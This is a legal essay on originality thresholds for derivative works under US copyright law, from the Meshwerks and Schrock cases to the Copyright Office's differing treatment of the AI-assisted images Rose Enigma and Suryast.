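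### Digital cars and toy trains

By the time of the last two cases, *Feist* had established that hard work alone does not earn a copyright. Toyota wanted digital models of its vehicles for its 2004 advertising, and the company Meshwerks did the first stage of the work. Its staff covered each vehicle with a grid of tape and used a mechanical arm to measure the points where the lines crossed. Software joined the points into a wire frame. The staff then adjusted the lines by hand and added the wheels, headlights and door handles from photographs. By Meshwerks' count, about 90% of the points in a finished model came from this handwork. Measuring and handwork together took nearly 80 to 100 hours per vehicle. Another company added the colour, texture and lighting.

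Meshwerks said it had sold its wire-frame models of Toyota cars for a single television commercial, and it sued when they appeared in other advertisements. In *Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc.*, Judge Gorsuch (2008), writing for the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, held that the models had no copyright. Setting aside everything that came from Toyota's designers, he found nothing original, because Meshwerks had not chosen any lighting, background or angle. Moving the cars from three dimensions to two did not make the models original either, because changing the medium does not stop a work from being a copy.

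Gorsuch judged the finished product and gave no weight to the skill or labour, even if creative, that went into it. He treated Meshwerks' intention to copy the cars accurately as further evidence against originality, although he accepted that an artist can create something original by accident. He expressed no view on copyright in the later versions with colour and lighting.

William Patry (2008), whose copyright treatise Gorsuch cites several times, found the opinion persuasive but had doubts about the result. There is some reason for doubt, because the staff had to use visual judgment when they moved measured points to make a flat picture of a car look convincing. But if they did the job well, that judgment produced only an accurate depiction of the car.

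Daniel Schrock's product photographs were also accurate, but he won on originality. Learning Curve made toys based on the *Thomas & Friends* trains under licence from HIT Entertainment. It paid Schrock more than $400,000 over about four years to photograph its products, then stopped hiring him but kept using some of his pictures. The trial court dismissed his infringement suit, and the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision in *Schrock v. Learning Curve International, Inc.* (2009), in an opinion by Judge Sykes.

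Schrock had used the camera and lighting to make the toys look friendlier and a little better than they did on the shelf. Sykes found just enough variation in angle, perspective, lighting and dimension to distinguish Schrock's photographs from the toys. His copyright was "thin", covering only those additions, but it protected him against someone using the photographs themselves. Schrock may well have spent less time lighting a toy engine than Meshwerks spent on a single truck, but his photographs qualified because his choices were visible in them.

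Courts and commentators disagree on whether a photograph of a copyrighted toy is a derivative work. Sykes assumed that it was, without deciding the question, and said the originality test would be the same either way. The classification does affect how much the copyright covers.

The trial court had relied on another part of *Gracen*, where Posner suggested that an artist needs permission from the older work's owner both to make a new version and to copyright it. Schrock had permission to take the photographs but not to copyright them. Sykes called Posner's suggestion mistaken and noted that it was not the basis for the decision in *Gracen*. Copyright in a lawful derivative work belongs to its author automatically, as it does with any other work.

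A contract can, however, give the copyright in someone's additions to a work to another party. In an earlier case, the court enforced an agreement between the accounting firm Price Waterhouse and an employee that the firm would own a programmer's improvements to its software. In Schrock's case, HIT claimed that its licence reserved all rights in works based on its characters, but the licence was not in the record. Sykes therefore sent the case back for the trial court to find out what the parties had agreed. An artist who works from someone else's picture should check whether the terms of her permission give away the copyright in her own additions.

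### Is the threshold higher for derivative works?

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "substantial". In *Batlin*, the Second Circuit asked for some "substantial, not merely trivial" originality. *Gracen* turned this into a requirement that the new work be substantially different from the old one, which is a different test. If an illustrator imaginatively redraws one face in a crowd scene, the new face is much more than a trivial contribution, but the scene as a whole has hardly changed.

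The main argument for a higher threshold is that, without one, the first person to adapt a picture could obstruct everyone who adapts it later. Both *Batlin* and *Durham* contain versions of this argument. Meskill wrote that originality has "particular significance" when the older work is still under copyright, but he applied the ordinary standard from *Batlin*.

The argument against a separate test for derivative works is that Congress did not enact one. Section 102 protects original works of authorship, and section 103 includes derivative works among them. The House committee wrote that the same criteria apply to entirely original works and to those containing older material. Gorsuch agreed in a footnote that the analysis should be the same for both. Sykes reports that the leading treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, criticized Posner for reading "substantial" out of context, and that the Third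 Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected his interpretation in a case about troll dolls.

Sykes then restated the rule for the Seventh Circuit. Derivative works need no more originality than other works, but they must contain enough nontrivial variation to be distinguishable from the older work "in some meaningful way". The variation can be small. She cites a decision in which an illustration of Paddington Bear qualified because many minor changes together gave him a "different, cleaner 'look'". In another, an embroidered version of an older Peter Pan embroidery qualified because it had a new three-dimensional look.

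Tushnet (2009), in *Seventh Circuit rejects Gracen, tries again*, reads the *Schrock* opinion as rejecting the fundamentals of *Gracen*. Sykes more cautiously presented it as clarifying how to read *Gracen* alongside *Batlin*, and she did not say whether Gracen's painting would now qualify. It probably would, since Posner himself saw perceptible differences. Shoppers also preferred her Dorothy to those of the other contestants, who had received photographs from the film too, which suggests that each painter had added something of their own.

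The case for a single threshold is stronger. It fits the statute, and courts can instead deal with overlapping claims by giving a derivative work a thin copyright, which a later artist infringes only by copying the additions. Borrowing still makes the threshold harder to reach in practice. Someone who paints a harbour from life can rely on her viewpoint, composition and colours. If she closely follows another person's photograph, the viewpoint and composition are already the photographer's, and she has to reach the same threshold with her other choices.

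### When the layers have different owners or end at different times

In *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a dispute between the owners of Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* and the owner of the Cornell Woolrich short story it was based on. When Woolrich sold the film rights, copyright lasted 28 years and could be renewed for a second term. He promised to transfer the rights again for the second term, but he died before he could renew. His executor renewed the copyright and sold the rights in the story to Sheldon Abend, who sued when the film's owners re-released the film.

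The Court held that the film's owners needed Abend's permission to keep using Woolrich's story. They kept their copyright in what the filmmakers had added, such as the dialogue and the camera work, but it did not give them the right to use the story. Abend did not acquire the film. The case depended on a renewal system that Congress has since abolished for new works, but the same division of rights applies to any derivative work once permission to use the original work runs out.

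A second type of dispute arises when one layer has lost its protection. A merchandise company called AVELA took images of Dorothy, the Tin Man, Scarlett O'Hara and other film characters from old posters and lobby cards. The Eighth Circuit appeals court recounts that the posters and cards had been distributed without the copyright notice the law then required, and that Warner Bros., which owned the films, conceded it had no registered copyright in the publicity material. A law firm's commentary, Sullivan's *Public Domain Rights and Copyright Clash Over The Wizard of Oz* (2012), explains that reproducing a complete poster did not infringe any copyright. But the court considered the characters separately because the films had developed them further. AVELA could print Dorothy as she appeared on a poster, but that did not entitle it to use everything the film had added to her.

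*Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate* (2014) arose when most of the Sherlock Holmes stories were in the public domain in the United States but ten late ones were still under copyright. Leslie Klinger was editing a book of new Holmes stories by other writers, and the estate demanded a licence fee. It argued that Arthur Conan Doyle had kept developing Holmes and Watson through the last stories, so the characters as a whole should stay protected until the last copyright expired.

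Posner, again writing for the Seventh Circuit, disagreed. Anyone could use the two characters as they appeared in the older stories, and the estate could protect only what the ten late stories had added. If the estate had been right, an author could extend the copyright in a character indefinitely by publishing another story about him every few years. Likewise, someone who retouches a public-domain photograph may own the retouching, but everyone else can still use the original photograph.

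### A painter and a photograph

Suppose a photographer poses a fisherman mending a net on a pier and photographs him in black and white from low down, with light from one side. With the photographer's permission, a painter makes an oil painting from the photograph. She keeps the pose and the low viewpoint but invents all the colours, putting a yellow jacket against violet water. She stretches the man's back into a long curve, doubles the size of his hands and replaces the empty sky with a flock of gulls.

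Under the ordinary test she has clearly added enough. The copyrights in the finished painting divide roughly like this:

| What appears in the painting | Which copyright covers it |
|---|---|
| Low viewpoint and framing | The photographer's |
| Pose and pattern of light and shade, so far as they survive | The photographer's |
| Particular combination and placement of colours | The painter's |
| New contours of the back and hands | The painter's for the reshaping; the photographer's for any of his expression that remains recognizable |
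| Gulls, as she drew and arranged them | The painter's |
| The man's actual features, the idea of a fisherman mending a net, the use of oil paint | Neither |

A company that wants to sell posters of the painting needs permission from both the painter and the photographer. The photographer can publish a colour version of his photograph, but he may infringe the painter's copyright if he copies her arrangement of colours, even though she started from his picture. Another painter who gets the photographer's permission can also make the hands large, because exaggeration is only an idea, but she cannot copy the first painter's particular curves.

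The copyrights also end at different times. If the photographer dies thirty years before the painter, his copyright will normally expire thirty years before hers. From then on, anyone can use his photograph or copy its viewpoint and pose from the painting, but her colours, reshaped figure and gulls remain protected. If the photograph had been in the public domain from the start, her copyright would have covered the same additions, and she would not have needed permission.

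With smaller changes, she might get no copyright. An exact copy in oils would probably not qualify, however long it took her, because the only real difference would be the medium. One flat patch of yellow on the jacket would probably be too trivial as well. Redrawing the face or reworking the light across the whole picture could be enough, even if the fisherman remained instantly recognizable. All this assumes she used the photograph lawfully, since section 103(a) denies protection to any part of a work that uses copyrighted material unlawfully.

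## Does a person's drawing or photograph stay protected in the output?

When a model generates an image from an artist's drawing, only the drawing has a human author. The artist keeps her copyright in the drawing whatever the model does with it, but she may prefer to register the output, because that is the picture she will publish and others may copy. The Copyright Office allowed this for *Rose Enigma*, which Kris Kashtanova began as a pen drawing, and refused it for *Suryast*, which Ankit Sahni began as a photograph. In 2025 the Office attributed the difference to what a viewer can see in each output. But it had refused *Suryast* for other reasons, which would also have ruled out *Rose Enigma*.

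### Rose Enigma

Kashtanova had already lost an argument with the Office over the Midjourney images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. A month later they submitted *Rose Enigma*, partly to teach the Office about other ways of using AI, according to the Center for Art Law. For this image, they drew a mask-like face in pen, with roses on top, and gave the drawing to Stable Diffusion.

The prompt began "a young cyborg woman (((roses))) flowers coming out of her head" and specified photorealism, cinematic lighting and a lot of detail. The triple brackets give the word "roses" extra weight. Kashtanova also used a separate tool to control the viewer's perspective on the woman.

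In a letter supporting the application, Kashtanova's lawyers argued that the artist was the author of the image. They claimed that Stable Diffusion was only an "assisting instrument" and that Kashtanova had "forced" it to realize a mental conception (Hu, 2023, *Artist Seeks Copyright Of AI Artwork That Uses Own Drawing*). This language follows the established tests. The Office has asked since 1965 whether a computer merely assists a human author, and the Supreme Court looked for a mental conception behind Sarony's photograph. The lawyers also went through the prompt phrase by phrase, tracing "cinematic lighting," for instance, to a taste for harsh shadows that Kashtanova had developed as a professional photographer.

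They added that the image was "not random", since anyone who used the same models, text and drawing would generate it too. This argument is weak because a repeated run also reproduces what the model contributed.

The Office registered the work, but only in part. The application had disclaimed "any non-human expression". As the U.S. Copyright Office explains in its January 2025 report, this included the realistic, three-dimensional rendering of the nose, lips and rosebuds, and the lighting and shadows in the background. The realism and lighting that the lawyers had credited to the prompt therefore fell outside the registration. What the Office found clearly perceptible in the output all came from the pen drawing:

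- the outline of the mask
- the positions of the nose, mouth and cheekbones within it
- the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds
- the shape and placement of four leaves

The registration, VAu001528922, is dated 21 March 2023, the day the lawyers published their letter. This is probably the effective date, the day the Office received a complete application, because the Center for Art Law still described the application as pending on 8 December.

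The Office added a note that narrows the registration further. Kashtanova's own pictorial work counts only if it is "unaltered", if it is "separable" from what the AI made, and if a viewer can find it "clearly perceptible" in the deposit. The deposit is the copy of the work the applicant files, in this case the output.

"Unaltered" makes more sense if it refers to Kashtanova's expression rather than the ink marks, because the model redrew the whole picture and a registration limited to unaltered marks might cover nothing. A leaf, for example, can keep the outline Kashtanova gave it even though the model added a surface. "Separable" needs a similar reading, since Kashtanova's placement of the lips and the model's shading of them can be described separately but occupy the same part of the picture. The note does not list the protected features, so finding out exactly what it covers requires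 comparing the output with the drawing.

### Three refusals of Suryast

Sahni applied on 1 December 2021, more than a year before the Office issued its AI guidance. His photograph shows the sun dipping below a roofline under orange clouds. He gave it to the RAGHAV app, supplied van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style image and chose one number to set the amount of style transfer. He never told the Office what the number was, and he does not claim to have edited the result.

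On the form, Sahni named himself as author of "photograph, 2-D artwork" and the app, RAGHAV, as author of "2-D artwork". He gave the app's year of birth as 2020 and listed its contribution as a work made for hire, a category in which the employer or commissioning party counts as the author. When the Office asked how he had used the app, he sent a 17-page explanation in which he called the app's contribution "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own. That description made it harder for him to argue later that RAGHAV was just a tool.

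The Office then refused the application three times, on different grounds. In June 2022 it found that the picture lacked human authorship because whatever Sahni contributed could not be "distinguished or separated" from what the program produced.

Sahni asked the Office to reconsider and offered to remove RAGHAV as an author. He argued that the law does not require a human to create every part of a work. He also cited *SHL Imaging v. Artisan House*, a New York decision about photographs, and said that using RAGHAV was no different from modifying a picture with a camera, a filter or editing software.

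In April 2023 the Office refused again, this time because *Suryast* was a derivative work. It examined only what *Suryast* added to the photograph, and found that the app had generated all of it. Taking RAGHAV off the form would not have changed that. Managing IP's *US Copyright Office refuses AI-assisted 'derivative' work* reports that the Office also rejected the comparison with *SHL Imaging*, because the photographs in that case were not derivative works and nothing in the decision suggested that the photographer had altered them with software.

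Managing IP's *Weekly take* criticized the Office for raising the derivative-work point only on reconsideration, even though the Office had known from the start that Sahni had used a photograph. That procedural criticism is fair, but a restyled photograph clearly meets the statute's definition of a derivative work.

Sahni asked for a second reconsideration in July 2023, and the Review Board issued the final refusal on 11 December. The Board kept the derivative-work analysis but focused more on creative control, concluding that Sahni had exerted too little over how RAGHAV made the picture.

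### Sahni's arguments and the Board's answers

Sahni told the Board that RAGHAV was an assistive tool like a camera, a digital tablet or Photoshop, which will apply red and blue shades to a photograph when a user tells it to. The Board thought this contradicted his earlier explanation that the app generated a new image from features it had learned. How the app turned a sky into swirls depended on its design and training, and Sahni had given it no specific instructions about that. The Board added that even if RAGHAV were a simple filter, choosing a single number for its strength would be too slight a contribution to count.

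That is a good answer for the brushwork. Sahni's lawyer, Alex Garens, had warned after the April refusal that the same logic would leave almost anything made with an AI filter unprotected. He told Managing IP that creators would avoid such tools or hide their use of them. Concealment is a real risk, but creators would often lose less protection than Garens suggests. A photographer who uses AI to remove some grain has essentially copied her own photograph, and her copyright in the original still covers the copy.

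Sahni also listed features that he said were his own: the sunset, the clouds, the contours of the building, the sky filling the upper two thirds of the picture, and the style of *The Starry Night*. The Review Board of the U.S. Copyright Office replied that the app had controlled whether and where these features appeared and what colours they had. Sahni stressed that he had chosen one combination of inputs out of "nearly infinite" possibilities. The Board considered that choice only an idea, that of his photograph in the style of *The Starry Night*.

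The Board's view of the colours and the style is well supported. Sahni had said in another setting that the app chooses the palette and creates the brushstrokes, which the Board noted but did not rely on. Its point about placement is much weaker. Style transfer normally keeps the layout of the base image, and the Board itself quoted Sahni's description of a method that produces an image with the same "content". The sun is above that roofline because Sahni chose where to stand and when to press the shutter. Those choices are part of the photograph's expression, so the idea of restyling it does not account for them.

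Finally, Sahni denied that *Suryast* was a derivative work. He said it was not "substantially similar" to his photograph. He argued that the photograph was an early stage of the final picture, like a painter's sketch or a sculptor's clay, so the Office should consider everything he had contributed from the beginning. The Board answered that the photograph was a separate work because he had fixed it separately. It would not count the photograph's expression toward a registration of *Suryast*, even where that expression also appeared in *Suryast*. Sahni could apply to register the photograph, with the photograph itself as the deposit, but he could not register the version RAGHAV had made.

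This last argument was hard to reconcile with his list of features, because if the composition and the building's contours came through, the two pictures resemble each other in ways that matter. Without that resemblance, little of the photograph is left in the output to protect. The comparison with a sketch is also imperfect, because a painter who turns her sketch into a painting does the later work herself.

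### The expressive-input rule

The Office's January 2025 report took a different approach, separating instructions, which describe what the user wants, from expressive inputs, which are human-made material that the model can retain in its output. An illustrator might upload an original illustration and ask for different colours, or a writer might upload a first-person story and ask for it in the third person. Both people have supplied expression as well as an idea.

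The U.S. Copyright Office derived from this the rule that a person who supplies her own copyrightable work is the author of at least the part of the output in which that work is perceptible. Her copyright covers the perceptible human expression. It may also cover a creative selection, coordination and arrangement of the human and AI material, but it does not cover the AI elements on their own.

Our artist could apply the rule in three steps:

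1. Identify her own expression in the ink drawing, such as the contours of the face.
2. Compare the drawing with the untouched output. If her line for the cheek is still there, she is the author of that line in the output. If the model replaced her jaw with a different one, she is not the author of the new jaw, even though it is in the same place.
3. Disclaim the rest.

The second step could be difficult because the Office does not specify how much has to survive or who has to be able to see it. A viewer may spot the artist's cheek line at once with the drawing beside the portrait, but miss it without the drawing. The *Rose Enigma* note requires "clearly perceptible" authorship, while the general rule requires only that the work be perceptible. An output that keeps a softened, slightly shifted version of a drawn face might meet the general rule but not the standard in the note.

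The Office drew on public comments for its reasoning. The Digital Media Licensing Association, which represents image licensing businesses, argued that someone who supplies an illustration may have a stronger claim because only a "limited range of specific expressive output" is then foreseeable. The Kernochan Center at Columbia Law School argued that a starting image limits what the system can do on its own, so there is more evidence of human intervention than when a user applies prompts to an unknown starting point. The National Music Publishers' Association thought that creators who use AI to refine or recast their own earlier works may sometimes have legitimate claims in the results.

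These comments support two different rules. Under the broader rule, a drawing matters because it narrows the possible outputs, so the artist has some claim to have shaped the whole picture, including parts the model filled in. Under the narrower rule, it matters because her own lines are still there, and she has a claim only to those lines. The Office quoted the foreseeability argument with apparent approval but adopted the narrower rule. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that the issue is the degree of human control, not whether the outcome is predictable, so it could hardly have adopted the broader rule on foreseeability alone.

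The narrower rule is also easier to defend. The artist may learn to predict a highlight that the model adds, but she still hasn't decided its shape. The eyebrow she drew is her own expression, whether or not she could predict that it would survive in the output.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major film studios, told the Office that a drawing or photo can be a creative contribution "inseparable from the ultimate work". The Office cited this comment to support its rule, but its note on *Rose Enigma* limits protection to what is separable. The two positions are compatible only if people can describe the contributions separately even if they cannot separate them in the picture.

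The Office compared the resulting protection to copyright in a derivative work. In both cases, the copyright covers only one person's contribution. But a painter who adapts a photograph gets copyright in the later material, whereas Kashtanova's registration covers expression from the earlier drawing and excludes what the model added afterward.

### Do the two outcomes fit together?

In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office distinguished *Suryast* on the ground that the output "did not clearly show" the photograph, citing the last pages of the Board's reasoning. There the Board discusses control, ideas and the separate status of the photograph, but it does not find that the photograph is hard to see. It even refers to the photograph's "expressive elements that also appear in the Work". The Board used that phrase while rejecting Sahni's argument, so calling it a finding would overstate it,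 but the wording implies that some of the photograph's expression survived.

Several accounts now explain the cases by whether the person's contribution can be perceived in the output. Ladhani (2026), in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, calls this one of the biggest differences between the cases and concludes that Sahni's contribution could no longer be distinguished. She relies on the Office's June 2022 statement that it could not distinguish or separate the human authorship. But by April 2023 the Office was relying on a different ground, and material that is hard to separate can still be visible, as in *Rose Enigma*, where the drawn mouth and the model's shading are thoroughly mixed but can both be seen.

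The pictures do not clearly support the Office's footnote. Masutani (2023), in *Generating a Body of Generative AI Case Law*, writes that *Suryast* is recognizable as a "heavily stylized version" of the photograph. The sun is still the focal point, and the building still has its slatted privacy fence. IP & Media Law Updates also describes the photograph as directly perceptible in the output.

Sahni did not design the fence, so recognizing it in the output does not settle whether his expression survived. Kashtanova invented every leaf in the drawing, so any leaf that survives is Kashtanova's expression. A photographer's expression lies in choices such as viewpoint, framing, timing and light. Style transfer removed much of the original colour and light from *Suryast*, but the framing and the position of the sun against the roof seem to have survived. Daniel Schrock won his case over photographs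 of toy trains because of choices like these. Applied fairly, the 2025 rule would probably give Sahni some protection, but much less than copyright in the whole picture.

The table compares the two works on the points that the Office has relied on at different times.

| | *Rose Enigma* | *Suryast* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Pen drawing by the applicant | Photograph by the applicant |
| Separate work that existed before the output | Yes | Yes |
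| Who determined the new rendering, in the Office's view | The model | The model |
| Human expression visible in the output | Outline, placement of features, stems, leaves | Probably framing and viewpoint |
| AI material disclaimed | Yes | No |
| Result | Limited registration | Refusal |

The second row is a serious problem for the Board's reasoning. Kashtanova's drawing existed on paper before Stable Diffusion processed it, just as Sahni's photograph existed before he opened the app. If the Office had treated the drawing as the Board treated the photograph, it would have considered only what the output added to it, found nothing but the model's rendering, and told Kashtanova to register the drawing separately. The third row does not resolve this problem, because the Office registered *Rose Enigma* without finding that Kashtanova had controlled the rendering.

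The argument from foreseeability would favour Sahni, because his three inputs should have produced the same picture every time, while a different seed could have changed Kashtanova's.

The Office most likely changed its approach and then described the earlier refusal in the new terms. The 2025 rule is an improvement because it focuses on the picture and explains why a person should not lose credit for expression that remains in it. But the Board did not apply that rule to Sahni. This matters for the lawsuit he filed in 2026, because courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

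### Was The Starry Night an input or training data?

The Office's footnote contains another discrepancy. It says the RAGHAV app "had been trained on" *The Starry Night* and was instructed to apply that style to the photograph. But in the decision it cites, the Review Board of the U.S. Copyright Office describes training on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures, and then on a set of content and style images. Sahni supplied *The Starry Night* himself when he made the picture. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that is challenging his registration in Canada, also lists the painting as a user input. A copy might conceivably have been in the training set too, but the Board made no such finding.

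Developers choose a model's training data, but Sahni chose *The Starry Night* and uploaded it. By treating the painting as training data, the Office left out one of the few creative choices Sahni made while using the app.

Correcting the mistake would not win Sahni's case, though. Van Gogh's expression in the painting is in the public domain, so Sahni does not own any of it that is perceptible in the output. His own contribution was the decision to combine the painting with the photograph. The Board knew about this decision and treated it as an unprotectable idea. He might do better by presenting it as selection and arrangement, but pairing one photograph with one very famous painting is a weak basis for a claim.

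### Does the disclaimer explain the results?

Unlike Kashtanova, Sahni did not exclude the AI material from his claim. Even after offering to remove RAGHAV from the application, he still claimed all of the "2-D artwork", including the brushwork. The Board therefore considered whether his decisions made him the author of the entire picture, and it was probably right to refuse him on that question.

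Sahni may simply have asked for too much. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* advises applicants to look to *Rose Enigma* when deciding what to disclaim. The Board noted that the Office had registered about 100 works in 2023 whose applicants had disclaimed AI-generated material. Sahni applied before the Office published its disclaimer instructions, but they were available when he went to the Board.

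IP & Media Law Updates suggests it is unclear what the Office would have wanted him to disclaim, since the photograph was his and he had chosen the style. But it seems he could have excluded "stylized brushwork and colour generated by artificial intelligence" and claimed the photographic composition. His own 17-page explanation already treated the app's contribution as distinct.

But under the Board's reasoning, that disclaimer would not have let him register *Suryast*. Without the app's rendering, only expression from the photograph would have remained, and the Board had ruled that he must register the photograph separately. It did not offer to register *Suryast* in exchange for a disclaimer, as the Office had offered to register Jason Allen's Photoshop edits. The missing disclaimer therefore explains only why Sahni could not register the whole image.

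Some of the resistance may reflect concern that a small human contribution could protect a large amount of AI material. When the Board's decision came out, IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Affirms its Fourth Refusal to Register Generative AI Work* (2023) quoted a warning that a copyrightable starting work could open a "loophole" to protection for parts of the finished work no human made. A limited registration addresses this concern fairly well. If a company copies the lighting from *Rose Enigma* but none of Kashtanova's contours or arrangement, the registration does not help Kashtanova stop it.

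In *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law*, Guan (2026) proposes making such limits routine. Guan argues that asking who had ultimate control obscures the human originality in mixed works, including *Suryast*. Applicants would document their contributions, and the Office would add standard notes to certificates distinguishing protected human expression from unedited machine detail. A note naming Kashtanova's mask outline and four leaves would be more useful to the public than a general reference to perceptible human authorship.

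The case is harder when the model changes very little. Masutani imagines Sahni setting the style transfer to 1 on a scale from 1 to 1,000 and arguing that he has nothing to disclaim because the app's contribution is *de minimis*. The output would look almost exactly like his photograph, so under the 2025 rule he would be the author of virtually everything visible in it. The Board's approach would still require him to register the photograph instead, which makes sense at that setting because the two pictures are practically the same work. At higher settings, the app adds more and the photograph becomes harder to see. The Office has not said at what point a photographer's claim to the output would end.

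## Is the copyright in the output new, and what does it cover?

Copyright in an ordinary derivative work covers what its maker added. In *Rose Enigma*, the model made all the additions, and the human expression the Copyright Office registered came from the earlier drawing, so it isn't obvious whether the registration reflects a new copyright or the existing one in the drawing.

There are three plausible explanations:

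- The drawing's existing copyright reaches into the output, and nothing new arises.
- The drawing and the output are stages of one continuing work.
- A new but narrow copyright arises in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the human and machine material.

The drawing's existing copyright best explains what is protected in an output that nobody has edited. The output cannot be a joint work by the artist and the model, because the U.S. Copyright Office takes the view that an AI system is not an author and cannot intend to merge its output with a person's contribution.

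### The drawing's existing copyright

The owner of the copyright in a drawing has the exclusive right to copy and adapt it, so she keeps her rights in her expression when it appears in another picture. The Ninth Circuit's *Enterprise Management Limited, Inc. v. Construx Software Builders, Inc* (2023) shows how far this protection extends. Mary Lippitt, a management consultant, made a one-page chart called "Managing Complex Change" and, in 2000, a revised version called "Aligning for Success". In 2016 Steve McConnell, a software executive, made a similar chart for a video, working from a school district's slides that credited another speaker.

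The trial judge told the jury that McConnell had not infringed if he copied some other work and not the registered chart. The Ninth Circuit held that this instruction was wrong, because someone who copies protected elements from an intermediate copy infringes the original "to the extent that the material copied derived from the underlying work".

By the same reasoning, anyone who copies the cheek line from our artist's photorealistic portrait copies her ink drawing, even if he has never seen the drawing. She can therefore stop him without a new copyright in the portrait. The Office's 2025 rule fits this explanation well, since it does not depend on what she added later. The separate certificate for *Rose Enigma* is not evidence of a new copyright, because registration only records a claim.

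The drawing's copyright covers the output only as far as the output resembles the drawing. In *Well-Made Toy Mfg. Corp. v. Goffa International Corp* (2003), a dispute over rag dolls, the Second Circuit repeated its rule that a later work is neither derivative nor infringing if it changes the original so much that the two are no longer substantially similar. If Sahni was right that *Suryast* was not substantially similar to his photograph, the photograph's copyright would not help him against anyone who copied *Suryast*.

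In July 2026, a New York federal judge dismissed a freelance artist's claims that the publisher Hachette had used AI to turn his artwork into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. The judge ruled that the artist had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. An artist who generates an output from her own drawing at a high strength may also be unable to show that the two are substantially similar.

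This explanation leaves out the arrangement of human and AI material, which the Office thought copyright might protect. The copyright in a pen drawing cannot cover that arrangement, because the drawing contains no AI material.

### One work made in stages

Sahni argued that his photograph was an early stage of *Suryast*, which would have avoided the rule that examiners look only at the new authorship in a derivative work. The Review Board of the U.S. Copyright Office answered that he had fixed the photograph separately. It relied on the first part of the statutory definition of "created", under which a work is created when someone first fixes it in a copy.

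Under the same definition in section 101 of the U.S. Code, if someone prepares a work over time, the portion she has fixed so far "constitutes the work as of that time". If she prepares it in different versions, each version is a separate work.

The Board's reasoning would therefore turn every fixed stage of a work into a separate work. A novelist fixes each chapter when she saves the file, and a painter fixes her underdrawing when she puts charcoal on the canvas, but neither makes a separate work each time. The Board needed to show that the photograph and *Suryast* were separate versions, not stages of one work. It probably could have, because the photograph was complete and still exists as its own file, and RAGHAV generated a whole new picture from it. Kashtanova's drawing was likewise a finished work on paper.

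The case for a continuing work is stronger with inpainting. Suppose a photographer masks the sky in her picture of a pier, has a model fill it in, and then paints gulls over the new sky. The pier stays exactly as she took it, apart from any slight change in encoding. Even so, she would have no copyright in the sky the model generated. Calling the picture one work would help her register the pier, but it would not expand her copyright.

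She may not need the argument. The U.S. Copyright Office (2021) says in its practice manual, the *Compendium*, that applicants can usually register just the latest version of an unpublished work, and that the registration then covers unpublished expression carried over from earlier versions. Its examples are a screenplay that has gone through several drafts and a website whose owner has revised it. The Office adds that the author of a derivative work generally does not have to limit her claim if the work is based only on her own unpublished and unregistered material.

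*Rose Enigma* fits that rule. Its registration number begins with VAu, the prefix for unpublished works of visual art, and the expression the Office accepted came from an earlier drawing. *Suryast* might fit too. The Board invited Sahni to apply to register the photograph, so he had apparently not done so already, but it did not say whether he had published it. If he had not, he had a good argument under the manual for counting whatever expression from the photograph was still visible. The Board cited the same part of the manual to support its point that versions are separate works, but it did not discuss the rule about unpublished material.

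The Office could reply that a later version must itself contain some new human expression, since under the manual each version is protected only if the author contributed enough to it. That reading is possible, but *Rose Enigma* would also have failed under it.

Suppose our artist publishes her ink drawing by selling prints of it and later applies to register the portrait. Under the manual, she must exclude the drawing because it was already published, and she must also disclaim the skin and light that the AI model added. If she hasn't repainted the eyes, she may have nothing left to claim in the portrait, and she would do better to register the drawing itself.

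### A copyright in the combination

Copyright can protect a compilation even if it protects none of the parts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Claims to Copyright* (2012), a policy statement on compilations, quotes the three requirements that the Supreme Court in *Feist* drew from the statute. Someone must collect existing material and then select, coordinate or arrange it, and that selection, coordination or arrangement must make the result original.

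*Rose Enigma* does not clearly meet any of the three requirements. The drawing existed beforehand, but the model created the shading on the drawn face, so Kashtanova did not collect the shading from anywhere. Kashtanova arranged the leaves and rosebuds, but the model placed the highlights on them. Any originality in how the drawing and shading fit together therefore comes mostly from the model.

*Zarya of the Dawn* is different because Kashtanova chose the images and decided where each would go on the page. Its replacement registration covers "selection, coordination, and arrangement", as quoted in Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”*. The note on *Rose Enigma* does not mention selection or arrangement.

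The small number of elements is another difficulty. The U.S. Copyright Office generally doubts that combining only two or three elements can show enough creativity. In its manual, the Office applies a similar idea to collective works, such as anthologies, which must bring together a number of independent contributions. It considers a publication containing only three one-act plays to have too few. Kashtanova's drawing and the rendering make two elements. Counting each leaf, stem and rosebud would give a higher number, but she had already arranged those in the drawing, and the drawing's copyright covers that arrangement.

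The number of elements should not settle the matter, however. The Second Circuit protected sweater designs whose main elements were leaves and squirrels. The designer had coordinated them with autumn colours and a striped or four-panelled background, and arranged everything in an original pattern. The designs had few elements, but a person made all the choices. The better objection to a combination copyright in an unedited output is that the user did too little of the combining.

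The Office agreed with the Kernochan Center that choosing one picture from the options a system offers is not a creative act. A user has a stronger claim to copyright if she combines several inputs. For example, she might supply her drawing of a woman, her photograph of a kitchen and a generated vase, decide where each one goes and use masks to keep them there. She would then have arranged human and machine material much as Kashtanova arranged a comic page, and her copyright would cover that layout but not the vase.

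### Is an unedited output a derivative work?

The Copyright Act defines a derivative work in two sentences. Only the second, on revisions and other modifications, expressly requires the result to be an original work of authorship as a whole. But the first also uses the term "a work", and the Act protects only original works of authorship.

The Office has not been consistent about this. In April 2023 it called *Suryast* a "classic example" of derivative authorship, although it found that the app had made everything new in the picture. Eight months later the Office's Board quoted the two sentences defining a derivative work as if they were one, using an ellipsis to attach the words about originality to the first sentence. Under that version, a picture without enough human authorship could not be a derivative work. Yet the Board kept the derivative-work analysis and found too little human authorship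 in the picture.

By 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office was more careful, describing the protection for a perceptible starting image as "analogous to" that in a derivative work. It explained in a footnote that a person who edits an entirely AI-generated picture does not technically make a derivative work, because the original picture is not a work of authorship. With an unedited image-to-image output, the starting image is usually a work of authorship, such as a drawing, but the material the AI added has no human author.

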